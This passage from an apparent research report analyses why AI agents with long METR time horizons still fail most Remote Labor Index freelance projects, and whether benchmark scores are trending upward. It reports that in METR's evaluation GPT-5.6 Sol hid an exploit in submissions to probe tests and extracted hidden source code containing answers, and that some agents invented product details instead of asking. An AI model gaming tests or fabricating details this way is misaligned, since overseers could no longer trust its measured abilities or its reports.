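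Six models ran in two scaffolds, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With one revision allowed, they completed an average of 28.2% of all assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The gap was largest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which completed 27.3% in Hermes-Agent and 10.0% in OpenClaw. This large effect of changing the scaffold probably has little to do with learning from one assignment to the next, because Hermes-Agent was ahead on the first assignments even with no revisions allowed, by 57% to 40% on average. Hermes-Agent could have benefited from notes on earlier tasks, but it may also just be a better scaffold. It used nearly twice as many tokens as OpenClaw.

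Successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash did not steadily improve on this test. In the same scaffold, versions 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 completed 23.5%, 33.7% and 30.7% of the assignments. Together with the EBR-bench results, this makes learning on the job the weakness with the least evidence of progress, though that comparison rests on only one model line and one board game.

An inability to learn on the job probably explains little of the low score on the Remote Labor Index, because each project is independent of the others. It would matter more to an employer who expects an agent to need less supervision after six months.

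### Missing information

Missing information could matter a lot in ordinary work, although it can't explain most failures on self-contained tasks either. The best measurement is still from Salesforce's simulated customers, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on set procedures fell from 90% to 40% when it had to ask for the details. Few of the other changes in these experiments had such a large effect.

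The failures that Wang and colleagues describe suggest why. An agent that has to list "churned users" doesn't ask how the company defines the term and wrongly assumes it means anyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days. Another has to look up a product detail that the website doesn't list, and makes one up. In both cases the agent could carry on without asking, and a busy manager might not notice the guess in the finished report.

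In that study, 26% of the command-line failures came from trouble with instructions. That figure includes cases where the agent misread clear instructions, so the share due to missing information must be lower.

Better models asked more questions in the Salesforce test, but about a year later agents on OSWorld 2.0 still tended to guess rather than ask. A scaffold can give the agent a way to contact the user and an instruction to ask before making assumptions. But the agent must first notice that something is missing, and an agent that asked about every detail would not save the user any time.

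### Checking finished work

In 124 of the failed runs on the command-line jobs, the agent stopped before its time was up. In 14 of these, it had already scored at least 0.75, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that agents overestimate how much they have finished. Half of the 14 come from a single legal task, which seven different models abandoned with about 20 minutes left. The models may all have been overconfident, but the task may also have a requirement that is unusually hard to find.

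Either way, these cases explain little of the low success rate. If all 14 had become passes, the rate would have risen from 6.4% to 8.2%. Newer models may also be getting better at judging when to stop. Kimi K2.6 averaged a score of 0.11 when it stopped early, while Kimi K2.7 Code averaged 0.51.

Checking probably matters more when the agent gets no warning of a fault, as when early agents submitted empty files on the Remote Labor Index. None of these studies runs the same model on the same tasks with and without a separate critic, which would be the obvious way to measure what the critic adds.

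The *Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to a controlled experiment on why long tasks fail. It ran every agent once with a single submission per assignment, and once with a hint and a second submission if the first failed. The hint gave the part of the checklist where the work fell short, but not the exact fault. Sixteen of the 17 combinations of model and scaffold did better with this help, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, from 27.0% to 40.2% of assignments, and its number of fully completed tasks rose from 8 to 23 out of 120.

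It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the hint, because a second attempt might have succeeded without one. The two conditions were also separate runs, so luck played some part. DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw did slightly worse with the hint, falling from 11.3% to 10.0%.

An ordinary critic would also lack the reference materials and list of expected results that this grader had. It would have to find the faults itself, and would presumably miss some and object to things that are fine. But it could give more detailed comments and go through several rounds, so it might add more than 5.3 points.

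Giving a model accurate feedback can cost more than using a better model. With hints and second attempts, Sonnet 5 scored 40.2%, almost matching the 42.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored without them. But the full run cost $506 with Sonnet 5 and $411 with Opus 5.

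## Why agents can have long task horizons and still fail most projects

Agents usually fail more often as tasks get longer, and METR uses this tendency to estimate their time horizons. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about 12 hours. The median project in the Remote Labor Index took a freelancer 11.5 hours, yet Opus 4.6 completed 4.17% of the projects.

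### How METR measures a horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR first times people on its tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals with about five years' experience who work as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable times, so METR relied on an expert's estimate instead.

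Next, METR runs each model about six times on every task, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and α and β are the values that best fit the curve to that model's results. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

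The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averaged about 0.6 on METR's original tasks, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. With this slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 65% of six-hour tasks and 35% of 24-hour tasks. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person.

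GPT-4 has a task horizon of about 4 minutes. METR first estimated the horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, presumably because too few of them are that long.

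### The gap for one model

Some projects in the index are much shorter than the median and others much longer. If METR's typical curve applied to them, the short and long projects would roughly balance out, and a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete about 51% of the projects. For the same curve to give 4.17%, the horizon would have to be about nine minutes, nearly 80 times shorter. This calculation is rough, but any explanation has to account for a gap of about that size.

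Some obvious differences between the two tests don't explain why agents with long horizons fail most projects. METR warns that its horizons are based on what a new hire or contractor could do, rather than what an experienced employee who knows the project could do. That matters for office jobs, but the freelancers in the index also started with little context. The human times aren't strictly comparable either, because METR asked people to hurry and the freelancers reported their own hours. But if the freelancers worked slowly or overstated their hours, the projects required less work than the reported hours suggest, which makes the low score even more surprising.

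A weak setup probably explains part of the gap. Opus 4.6 ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product, probably without the critic agent that later models had. But even under far better conditions, Claude Fable 5 completed only 15.8% of the projects.

### Software and multimedia

METR's tasks are mostly software work, while the index is mostly multimedia work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares horizons on nine existing benchmarks. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in programming, mathematics contests and science questions. Their horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter. According to Epoch AI, people took a median of 112 seconds per task on the original OSWorld benchmark and succeeded about 73% of the time. The best agents at the time scored just over 40%.

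If Opus 4.6's horizon were 40 to 100 times shorter on the index than on METR's tasks, it would be 7 to 18 minutes, and METR's typical curve would predict a score of about 3% to 7%. That range includes the actual score, but the match is probably partly luck. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume the slope of the curve, and it calls its estimates noisy. The OSWorld paper also attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which have little to do with an agent's ability to design a ring.

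The comparison is also out of date. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld, so agents had largely overcome this weakness on two-minute tasks. They may still have been much worse at long jobs in a 3D program.

The Center for AI Safety says that agents on the index can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. They can do other jobs in minutes that take a person hours, including some digital art and coding. The type of work may therefore matter more than its length. But Opus 4.6 completed only ten projects, far too few to calculate a success rate for each of the 23 categories.

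### Tests and clients

METR uses a program to score its tasks, while people judge the index's projects by a client's standard. In METR's study of AI-written code, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about one-sixth as long when measured by maintainers' decisions instead of automated tests.

The same sixfold reduction would shorten Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to two. On METR's typical curve, it would then complete about 23% of the index. Stricter marking could therefore account for more than half of the missing successes, but 23% is still more than five times the actual score. The reduction was also measured on repairs to three software projects, and may not apply to animations and floor plans.

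On the index, the Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted only 18–19% of the projects by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, even though the judge is too lenient and both models are newer than Opus 4.6. The judge isn't equivalent to a software test, but the result fits the estimate from METR's study surprisingly well.

Automatic marking also gives a model the chance to cheat. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than for any public model it had previously run in the same scaffold. On one task the model hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. (OpenAI had to approve the post in which METR reported this.)

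METR checks for cheating both automatically and by hand, so cheating probably explains little of Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. Any cheating that METR missed would make the measured horizon too long.

### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues knew their tasks were tidier than ordinary work, so they rated them for "messiness". They listed 16 features that tend to make real work harder, such as a resource the agent can use up, an unfamiliar situation, or a need to coordinate with others in real time. The tasks had 3.2 of these features on average, and none had more than eight.

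Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each additional feature that made a task messier lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, and Kwa and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau. This evidence ends in early 2025 and covers no task as messy as writing a good research paper.

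By this estimate, a project with eight messy features would have a success rate almost 40 percentage points lower than an average METR task of the same length, or about 11% if the average task's rate were 50%. But nobody has rated the projects in the index for messiness, and they lack much of the mess of office work because the brief never changes and no project involves working with other people. Messiness may therefore explain less of the low score on the index than it would explain of failures in a real office.

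METR's newest results suggest that messiness still matters, even in METR's own field. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

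### Reliability

A 50% chance of success is not good enough for most employers. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple model of how reliability depends on length. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of human-equivalent work. To finish a two-hour task, it has to get through the first hour and then the second, so its chance of success is the square of its chance on a one-hour task. In general,

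success = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. As with a radioactive substance, the chance of survival halves with each additional h.

The formula also gives the horizon at other levels of reliability. For 80% success,

2^(−t/h) = 0.8, so t = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h

An agent that completes 12-hour tasks half the time could then do tasks of about 3.9 hours with 80% reliability. For 99% reliability, the tasks would have to be about 1/69 as long as the 12-hour tasks, or roughly ten minutes.

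METR's curves fall more gradually than this. With the average slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.20 times the 50% horizon, or 2.4 hours for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The version of METR's chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Mythos Preview. Since the model's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, the ratio is at most 0.25, though both horizons are uncertain at that length.

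For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the two curves give these chances of success:

| Length of task in human time | METR's typical curve | Ord's constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 86% | 92% |
| 3 hours | 77% | 84% |
| 6 hours | 65% | 71% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 48 hours | 23% | 6% |

Ord's basic idea could still be right despite the mismatch, because tasks of the same length may have different failure rates. If an agent had a half-life of 4 hours on half the tasks and 64 hours on the rest, its 50% horizon would be about 12 hours and its 80% horizon about 2.7 hours. The ratio would be 0.22, close to METR's, even though each kind of task follows Ord's formula exactly.

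There is good evidence that tasks differ like this. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If repeated runs were independent and task length determined the chance of success, all of a model's runs on the same task should have had the same result about 60% of the time, but they did 83% of the time.

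An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours is expected to fail about half of its 12-hour tasks, so a company shouldn't count on it to finish a 12-hour job. The horizon already accounts for that unreliability, so unreliability can't explain a score of 4%. For projects of the lengths in the index, Ord's formula predicts an average success rate of about 48%, close to what METR's curve predicts.

### When longer work isn't harder

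The calculations above assume that longer projects are harder for agents. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the index by grouping projects by how long they take humans. Success rates were flat or slightly higher for longer projects, so the center decided that a time horizon would not describe the results properly and does not report one.

For Opus 4.6 alone, ten successes would be weak evidence for this. Fable 5's 38 completed projects are more informative. If its success rate fell with project length as steeply as on METR's tasks, we would expect about 26 successes in the shortest third of the projects, 9 in the middle third and 3 in the longest. If its success rate were the same at every length, we would expect about 13 in each third. Chance is very unlikely to make one of these patterns look like the other.

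But length could still matter within each type of work. If, for example, the long projects in the index included more coding and the short ones more music, agents could do worse on longer projects within both categories while the overall success rate stayed flat across project lengths. This would be hard to detect with only a few dozen successes spread over 23 categories.

METR had found other cases in which obvious measures of size didn't predict success. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, probably because a longer video doesn't add steps to the task. On SWE-Lancer, the price of a job had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR considers a horizon meaningless if β is below 0.25 for most models, meaning that doubling a task's length changes the odds of success by less than a factor of 1.28.

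The largest study of this question is Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took descriptions of work tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and used GPT-4 to pick out those on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They had 41 models write answers to examples of these tasks, and people with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. The version from July 2026 covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 evaluations. (In a preliminary version from March, Mertens and colleagues described a larger effort with more than 10,000 tasks.)

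The models' answers were at least minimally sufficient 60% of the time, as good as an average worker's 50% of the time and better than that 27% of the time. Success fell only slightly with length. The table shows what would happen to a 60% success rate if a task became ten times as long:

| Source of the slope | Slope per tenfold increase | Success on the longer task |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET tasks, all models together | 0.27 | 53% |
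| METR's tasks, as re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues | 1.08 | 34% |
| METR's tasks, average slope for a single model | about 2.0 | 17% |

The last two rows probably differ because the middle one pools very weak and very strong models, which flattens the curve. However, when Mertens and colleagues fit separate curves for their own models, these were not generally much steeper than the pooled one. A slope of 0.27 per tenfold increase is only 0.08 per doubling, far below METR's threshold for a meaningful horizon.

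Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a "rising tide", in which models improve on short and long tasks alike, as opposed to a "crashing wave", in which they suddenly become able to do tasks of a certain length. The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, models would reach 88–97% on most of these tasks by 2030, although Mertens and colleagues give several reasons why it might not.

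The study probably makes long tasks look easier than they are. The models had all the necessary information in the prompt and wrote a single answer of at most 700 words. Some of the tasks supposedly take a person days, and so short an answer is unlikely to complete them. Perhaps people spend much of that time gathering information that the prompt already contains. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the reported times would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from METR's results. They consider this implausible, but for tasks like these it may be more plausible than they think.

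The slope in computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, almost the same as overall, so the difference in subject doesn't explain why the slope is flat. Mertens and colleagues suspect that METR's tasks are more deterministic, because an agent has to find a particular bug or implement a known algorithm. On such tasks one wrong step can ruin the result, whereas an evaluator may still accept a report with a weak paragraph.

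Their results also show that human judges aren't always harsh. People accepted 60% of the models' written answers as "minimally sufficient", but only 4% of Opus 4.6's freelance projects as matching a professional's work. The first standard is easier, but even when held to the level of an average worker, the models' written answers succeeded half the time. The index's low scores are more likely due to the need to produce working files in many formats, with all the tools that requires, than to the use of human judges.

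Even METR's own tasks don't get steadily harder with length. Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well over the whole range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume the pattern will stay regular for tasks longer than the current ones.

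A flat curve also makes the horizon very sensitive to the chosen success rate. Using data published by OpenAI and Google, Naam argues that the longest real internal tasks agents complete 80% of the time take about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Some of this gap exists because METR's contractors are new to their tasks, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster.

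A short 80% horizon does not necessarily mean that agents fail at nearly all longer tasks. In the O*NET study, the best models never reached 80% success on tasks longer than about five minutes, but they reached 60% on tasks of 1.5 hours. If success rates at OpenAI and Google also fall slowly as tasks get longer, agents with an 80% horizon of 9 or 16 minutes might still complete many tasks that take hours. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence that agents are unreliable on ordinary research tasks than that they can do only very short ones.

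### Which explanations have direct evidence

The Center for AI Safety's analysis by project length is the most direct evidence, because it uses the index itself. It found that length mattered little, which removes the original reason to expect Opus 4.6 to complete half of the projects. But it doesn't explain why the score was only 4%, since length also mattered little in the O*NET study, where the success rate was about 60%.

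The evidence on grading is also fairly direct, because people and automated graders marked the same code in one study and the same freelance projects in the other. People accepted much less in both studies, but the difference is too small to explain the whole gap. The type of work probably explains most of the rest, but that evidence comes from comparing benchmarks that also differ in tools, marking and task length. Messiness has a measured effect only on METR's tasks.

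A better test would give agents software and multimedia projects of similar length and have professionals in each field judge the results as clients would. If agents still did much better on the software projects, the type of work would be the main cause of the gap. If they did about equally badly on both, the 12-hour horizon would be due more to METR's clean tasks and automatic scoring than to agents being especially good at software.

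## Whether the scores are rising on a trend or meeting a limit

An agent that can't produce a floor plan today may manage it next year, or it may keep failing because its training doesn't teach it what a client would accept. Scores from a single date can't show which is more likely, so this table includes only tests with at least two dated scores.

| Test and measure | First best score | Latest best score | Did the setup change? |
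|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, projects accepted | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | Yes: more time and software, and a critic agent |
| First OSWorld, tasks completed | about 30%, July 2025 | 83.5%, June 2026 | Unclear |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | 54.8%, June 2026 | 72.6%, September 2026 | Yes: the test itself changed |
| Agents' Last Exam, original public tasks passed | 24.0%, June 2026 | 38.2%, November 2026 | Same tasks, possibly different scaffolds |
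| APEX-Agents, tasks completed | 24.0%, January 2026 | 33.5%, June 2026 | Unclear: the later score is self-reported |
| TheAgentCompany, tasks completed | 24.0%, December 2024 | 30.3%, 2025 | Yes: newer scaffold |
| SWE-Lancer, scores listed by LLM Stats | 37.3%, early 2025 | 66.3%, late 2025 | Unclear: the scores may cover different tasks |
| Vending-Bench 2, final balance | $5,478, before February 2026 | $11,182, July 2026 | No known change |
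| Epoch AI's own work, to its staff standard | none, October 2026 | none, November 2026 | No known change |

Every score in the table rose except Epoch's, where the two rounds were only weeks apart. But these are best scores, which a weaker new model can't lower. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, completed three projects (1.25%) on the Remote Labor Index, fewer than several older systems, and The Decoder notes that progress on the index doesn't neatly follow release dates. The table therefore shows how the strongest agent improved, and a typical new model may have improved less.

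### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

A score can't pass 100%, so it can't rise in a straight line forever. Forecasters often plot the log-odds of the score p, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which METR also uses in its curves. If the log-odds rise by the same amount each month, the score follows an S-curve, rising slowly near zero, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%.

The best score rose from 2.5% in late October 2025 to 15.8% at the start of July 2026. In log-odds, it rose from −3.66 to −1.67, a gain of 2.0 in eight months, or 0.25 a month. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, so at the same pace the best agent would reach it in another 6.7 months, in January 2027.

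Other curves through the same two points give very different dates:

| What stays constant each month | Predicted score for 9 November 2026 | Date of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 23% | March 2028 |
| Gain in log-odds | 35% | January 2027 |
| Growth rate (the score doubles every three months) | 43% | early December 2026 |

The last curve can't hold for long, since it would pass 100% in March 2027. Hinchcliffe (2026) warns in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the index's three-month doubling time describes past growth in a score that has a maximum.

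The actual score in November was 41.3%, above the S-curve and just below the doubling curve. Hinchcliffe, an industry analyst, attributes the figure to comparisons that Anthropic published when it released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The Dutch news article credits the Center for AI Safety. The two accounts agree on the score, but both are second-hand and may have a common origin.

The S-curve's near miss is less impressive than it looks because its starting point rests on only six successful projects. If Manus had completed three, the same method would have put 50% at the end of November 2026. If it had completed 12, the date would have been May 2027. The setup could also matter. If the improved setup of 2026 would have doubled Manus's score to 5%, or 12 projects, then the models improved more slowly than the scores did, and extrapolating the models' improvement alone would have given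 only 27% for November.

Progress between these dates was also uneven. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, raised the score only to 4.17%, so most of the gain up to July came later. By late September the S-curve predicted 27%, but Claude Opus 5.5, the best model released by then, scored 21.3%. Someone checking the forecast in September would have concluded that progress was slowing, but six weeks later they would have concluded the opposite.

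The jump to 41.3% also comes from a single model, Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 all scored between 17% and 22%. If another company's model scored about as high, it would be much less likely that the jump came from something specific to Fable 5.2's run, such as a larger budget.

If the November score is right, the log-odds of success have risen by an average of 0.27 a month since launch. At that pace, the best agent would reach 50% in late December 2026 and 80% in May 2027. These dates have the same problems as the earlier extrapolation, and 80% is further outside the range of the data.

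### What a trend and a limit would look like

If agents are improving on a trend, their scores on a fixed set of tasks should follow an S-curve towards the level of a competent person, and whole categories of failure should disappear. If they are meeting a limit, their scores should plateau below that level, and each new model should fail on the same kinds of project as the last.

The early part of both curves looks much the same. Suppose agents will never complete more than 70% of the projects in the index, or more than 50%. In the formula for log-odds, the ceiling then takes the place of 100%. For each ceiling, it is possible to calculate how fast agents must have moved along the curve to produce the three published scores:

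| Ceiling | Pace per month, October 2025 to July 2026 | Pace per month, July to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.54 |

A ceiling of 50% is hard to believe, because the pace would have had to double as agents were getting close to it. A ceiling of 70% requires only a modest acceleration, which the new setup alone could have caused. The scores are therefore evidence against a limit just above the current level, but they are weak evidence for or against one at 70% or 80%. A ceiling that high might not reflect a weakness of AI, since nobody knows what share of the projects a second freelancer would complete.

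Scores may meet a limit because developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI lists how far such training carries over to other work as an open question. Its own tests give some evidence that training does carry over. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. They also rebuild large programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But a computer can check puzzles and programs, and Epoch considers it less clear how well training carries over to work that is harder to check.

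Comparing Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1 gives a rough idea of whether checkable work is improving faster than less checkable work. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, it rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. In log-odds, the gain on freelance projects was about twice the gain on coding. If training helped only with checkable work, coding would more likely have shown the larger gain. However, Anthropic says the new model has better vision, which would be especially useful for design and video projects, so the larger gain could reflect that one improvement.

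Scores by category would be a better test of whether the same kinds of project stay unsolved. In July, the Center for AI Safety showed a category in which the work was improving but was not yet good enough. One client wanted a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a supplied voiceover. Newer models made smoother animations that followed the voice more closely, but even Fable 5's version was not acceptable. A project like this adds nothing to the score until a model produces acceptable work, and models could start doing so on several such projects at about the same time. That may be part of what happened in November.

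### What each test supports

The original OSWorld is the clearest evidence of a rising trend, since agents overtook people on it within a year. But completing its two-minute tasks is a much smaller achievement than finishing a commissioned project.

The evidence from the Remote Labor Index also favours a trend, though its speed is less certain. Results on Agents' Last Exam also suggest a rising trend. The best pass rate on its public tasks rose by about 0.13 log-odds a month between June and November, half the rate on the Remote Labor Index. In the hardest tier, the number of tasks passed rose from one to six out of 38. That tier consists of tasks that earlier models failed, so the rise probably overstates progress on hard work in general.

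OSWorld 2.0 scores suggest a rising trend, but only in partial credit. There is no newer completion rate, so agents may now get further into each task without finishing many more. APEX-Agents scores rose more slowly than the others. The simpler explanation is that the latest score dates from June and comes from a list of three models, though the slower rise could also be an early sign of levelling off. The scores for TheAgentCompany and SWE-Lancer are too old to show either a trend or a limit.

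Results on Vending-Bench 2 are mixed. The record balance doubled, but Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned less than an older model, which would be strange if skill at running a business simply improved with general ability. The scores could still be following a noisy upward trend.

Epoch's tasks provide the best evidence for a limit, because no model in Hong's November test met Epoch's standard for its staff. But a month is a very short time to see a plateau. If models still produce no usable work on the same tasks in late 2027, while scores on the Remote Labor Index approach the freelancers' level, the case for a limit on judgment-heavy work will be much stronger.

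### New tests for old ones

Test-makers often replace a test once agents do well on it. OSWorld has a harder second version, Cognition's FrontierCode has reached version 2.0, and OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2 than GPT-6 Astra, but it gives no absolute scores, so the rise could have been from 10% or from 80%.

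Low starting scores mostly result from how people design tests. A test on which every leading model scores 95% is useless for comparing them, so designers make tests harder until the models fail. They would do this whether agents were close to doing most jobs or very far away, so a low first score on each new test is weak evidence that agents are no closer to doing professional work. New tests also don't always start near zero, as the first scores on OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam show.

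The choice of fields has a similar effect. GDPx covers only fields where the strongest models should matter most. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, remark that many other tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, presumably because cheaper models do them well enough. A test that leaves out those tasks can track the best models, but its average score will stay low even as agents take over more ordinary work.

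The sceptics have a point about the tests that agents passed. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to grow more slowly than its list of benchmark successes. One reason they give is that designers often base a benchmark's difficulty on what earlier models could do instead of on what people can do. Epoch AI's Anson Ho finds GDPval the most disappointing example. OpenAI's model matched the experts within five months of the test's release, yet Ho saw only muted economic effects. He concludes that GDPval failed as an early indicator of automation.

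This shows that passing GDPval required less than doing the jobs it samples. Agents may still have made progress, because successor tests can be harder in ways that matter to an employer. OSWorld 2.0, for example, has much longer tasks.

A standard tied to human work avoids much of the problem. The freelancers' deliverables in the Remote Labor Index stay the same when a new model comes out, so the rise from 6 projects to 99 can't be the result of a changed standard. But if the Center for AI Safety or Scale AI releases a harder version and stops running the first, nobody will learn whether the S-curve would have continued to 80%.

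### Forecasts of agents doing remote work

Some people registered forecasts of the index while its best score was still around 4%. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, a market in which people bet play money, asked for the highest official score by the end of 2026. In February 2026 its probabilities were:

| Best score by the end of 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6% |
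| 10–20% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 24% |
| 30–40% | 18% |
| 40–50% | 11% |
| 50% or more | 22% |

(The published figures add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.) The median was about 30%, so the November score of 41.3% was higher than the bettors expected but well within the range they considered plausible. Their forecast was much better than one based only on the index's first few months, when the score rose by four projects.

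A cost rule could still affect the outcome. The agent's computing may not cost more than the equivalent human wages, a cap based on the cheapest projects. At a success rate of 41.3%, the cap would be below the median project price of $200. The July runs of Fable 5 had a budget of $150 each, so a more expensive run in November might not qualify. If a comparable index replaces this one, the question will use the new index, which could lower the answer without any agent getting worse.

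In March 2026, a much smaller market, Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?*, put the chance of reaching 80% at 65% for 2027 and 9% for 2026. Extrapolating from the November score also gives 2027, but the market deserves little weight because it had seven traders and still gave 2025 a 2% chance months after that year had ended.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the results of AI Digest's forecasting survey from the previous year. The median forecaster was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. That forecaster also expected AI to beat people at every cognitive task by 2030, and AI Futures Project says the accurate benchmark predictions would "naively" suggest that 2030 is on track. The inference is weak because forecasters who expected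 such AI after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner, so a year of benchmark scores did little to show which side was right.

Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January forecast of AI progress already looked too low by early March. The forecast was for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time by the end of the year.

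UNU's *Beyond the Hype* took the launch results as proof that AI was struggling to automate remote work, because agents failed more than 97% of the projects. That was a fair description of the agents of 2025 but a poor guide to the following year, since the best agent's failure rate had fallen to about 59% by November 2026. Jack Clark's expectation of a fast rise, published when the best score was 16.1%, has held up better so far, though his question about 80% remains open.

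Ho's forecasts about his own job are also unresolved. He was pessimistic about 2026 partly because agents were much worse at operating websites than at coding, though he saw both abilities improving at about the same rate. Even if agents succeed at all three of his tasks, they won't necessarily take his job, because the work left for people changes. If Claude becomes better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, someone still has to understand the guest's answers and ask good follow-up questions. Ho thinks people who reduce a job to one task and predict when AI will do it will usually expect automation too early.

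Ethan Mollick considers Fable 5.2 almost a general intelligence, but says that judgment excludes most actual jobs. In One Useful Thing, he describes asking it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sales representatives which parks and water projects cities are planning. It read public agendas from 201 local governments for the first issue. This is an impressive start, but the agents in Andon Labs' shops were better at setting up a business than at making money from it.

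Employment forecasts depend on more than what agents can do. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attributes the disagreement over "drop-in remote workers" partly to how quickly businesses adopt AI, how well it substitutes for people, and what it costs. Employers have also overestimated job cuts. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that only 14% said it had done so by 2026, and that 39% expected reductions over the next year.

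## What office and freelance results imply for automated AI research

Sceptics can turn the low scores into an argument that an intelligence explosion is not near:

1. An intelligence explosion requires AI to do AI research with little human help.
2. AI research is messy and open-ended.
3. Agents fail at most messy, open-ended work.
4. So agents can't do AI research with little help, and an intelligence explosion is not near.

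Even if the premises are all true, they describe only what agents can do now. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so concluding that automated AI research is not near also requires a reason to think such gains will stop. The claim that agents fail at most messy work comes from tests of multimedia and office work, which contain little AI research.

### Research that a computer can check

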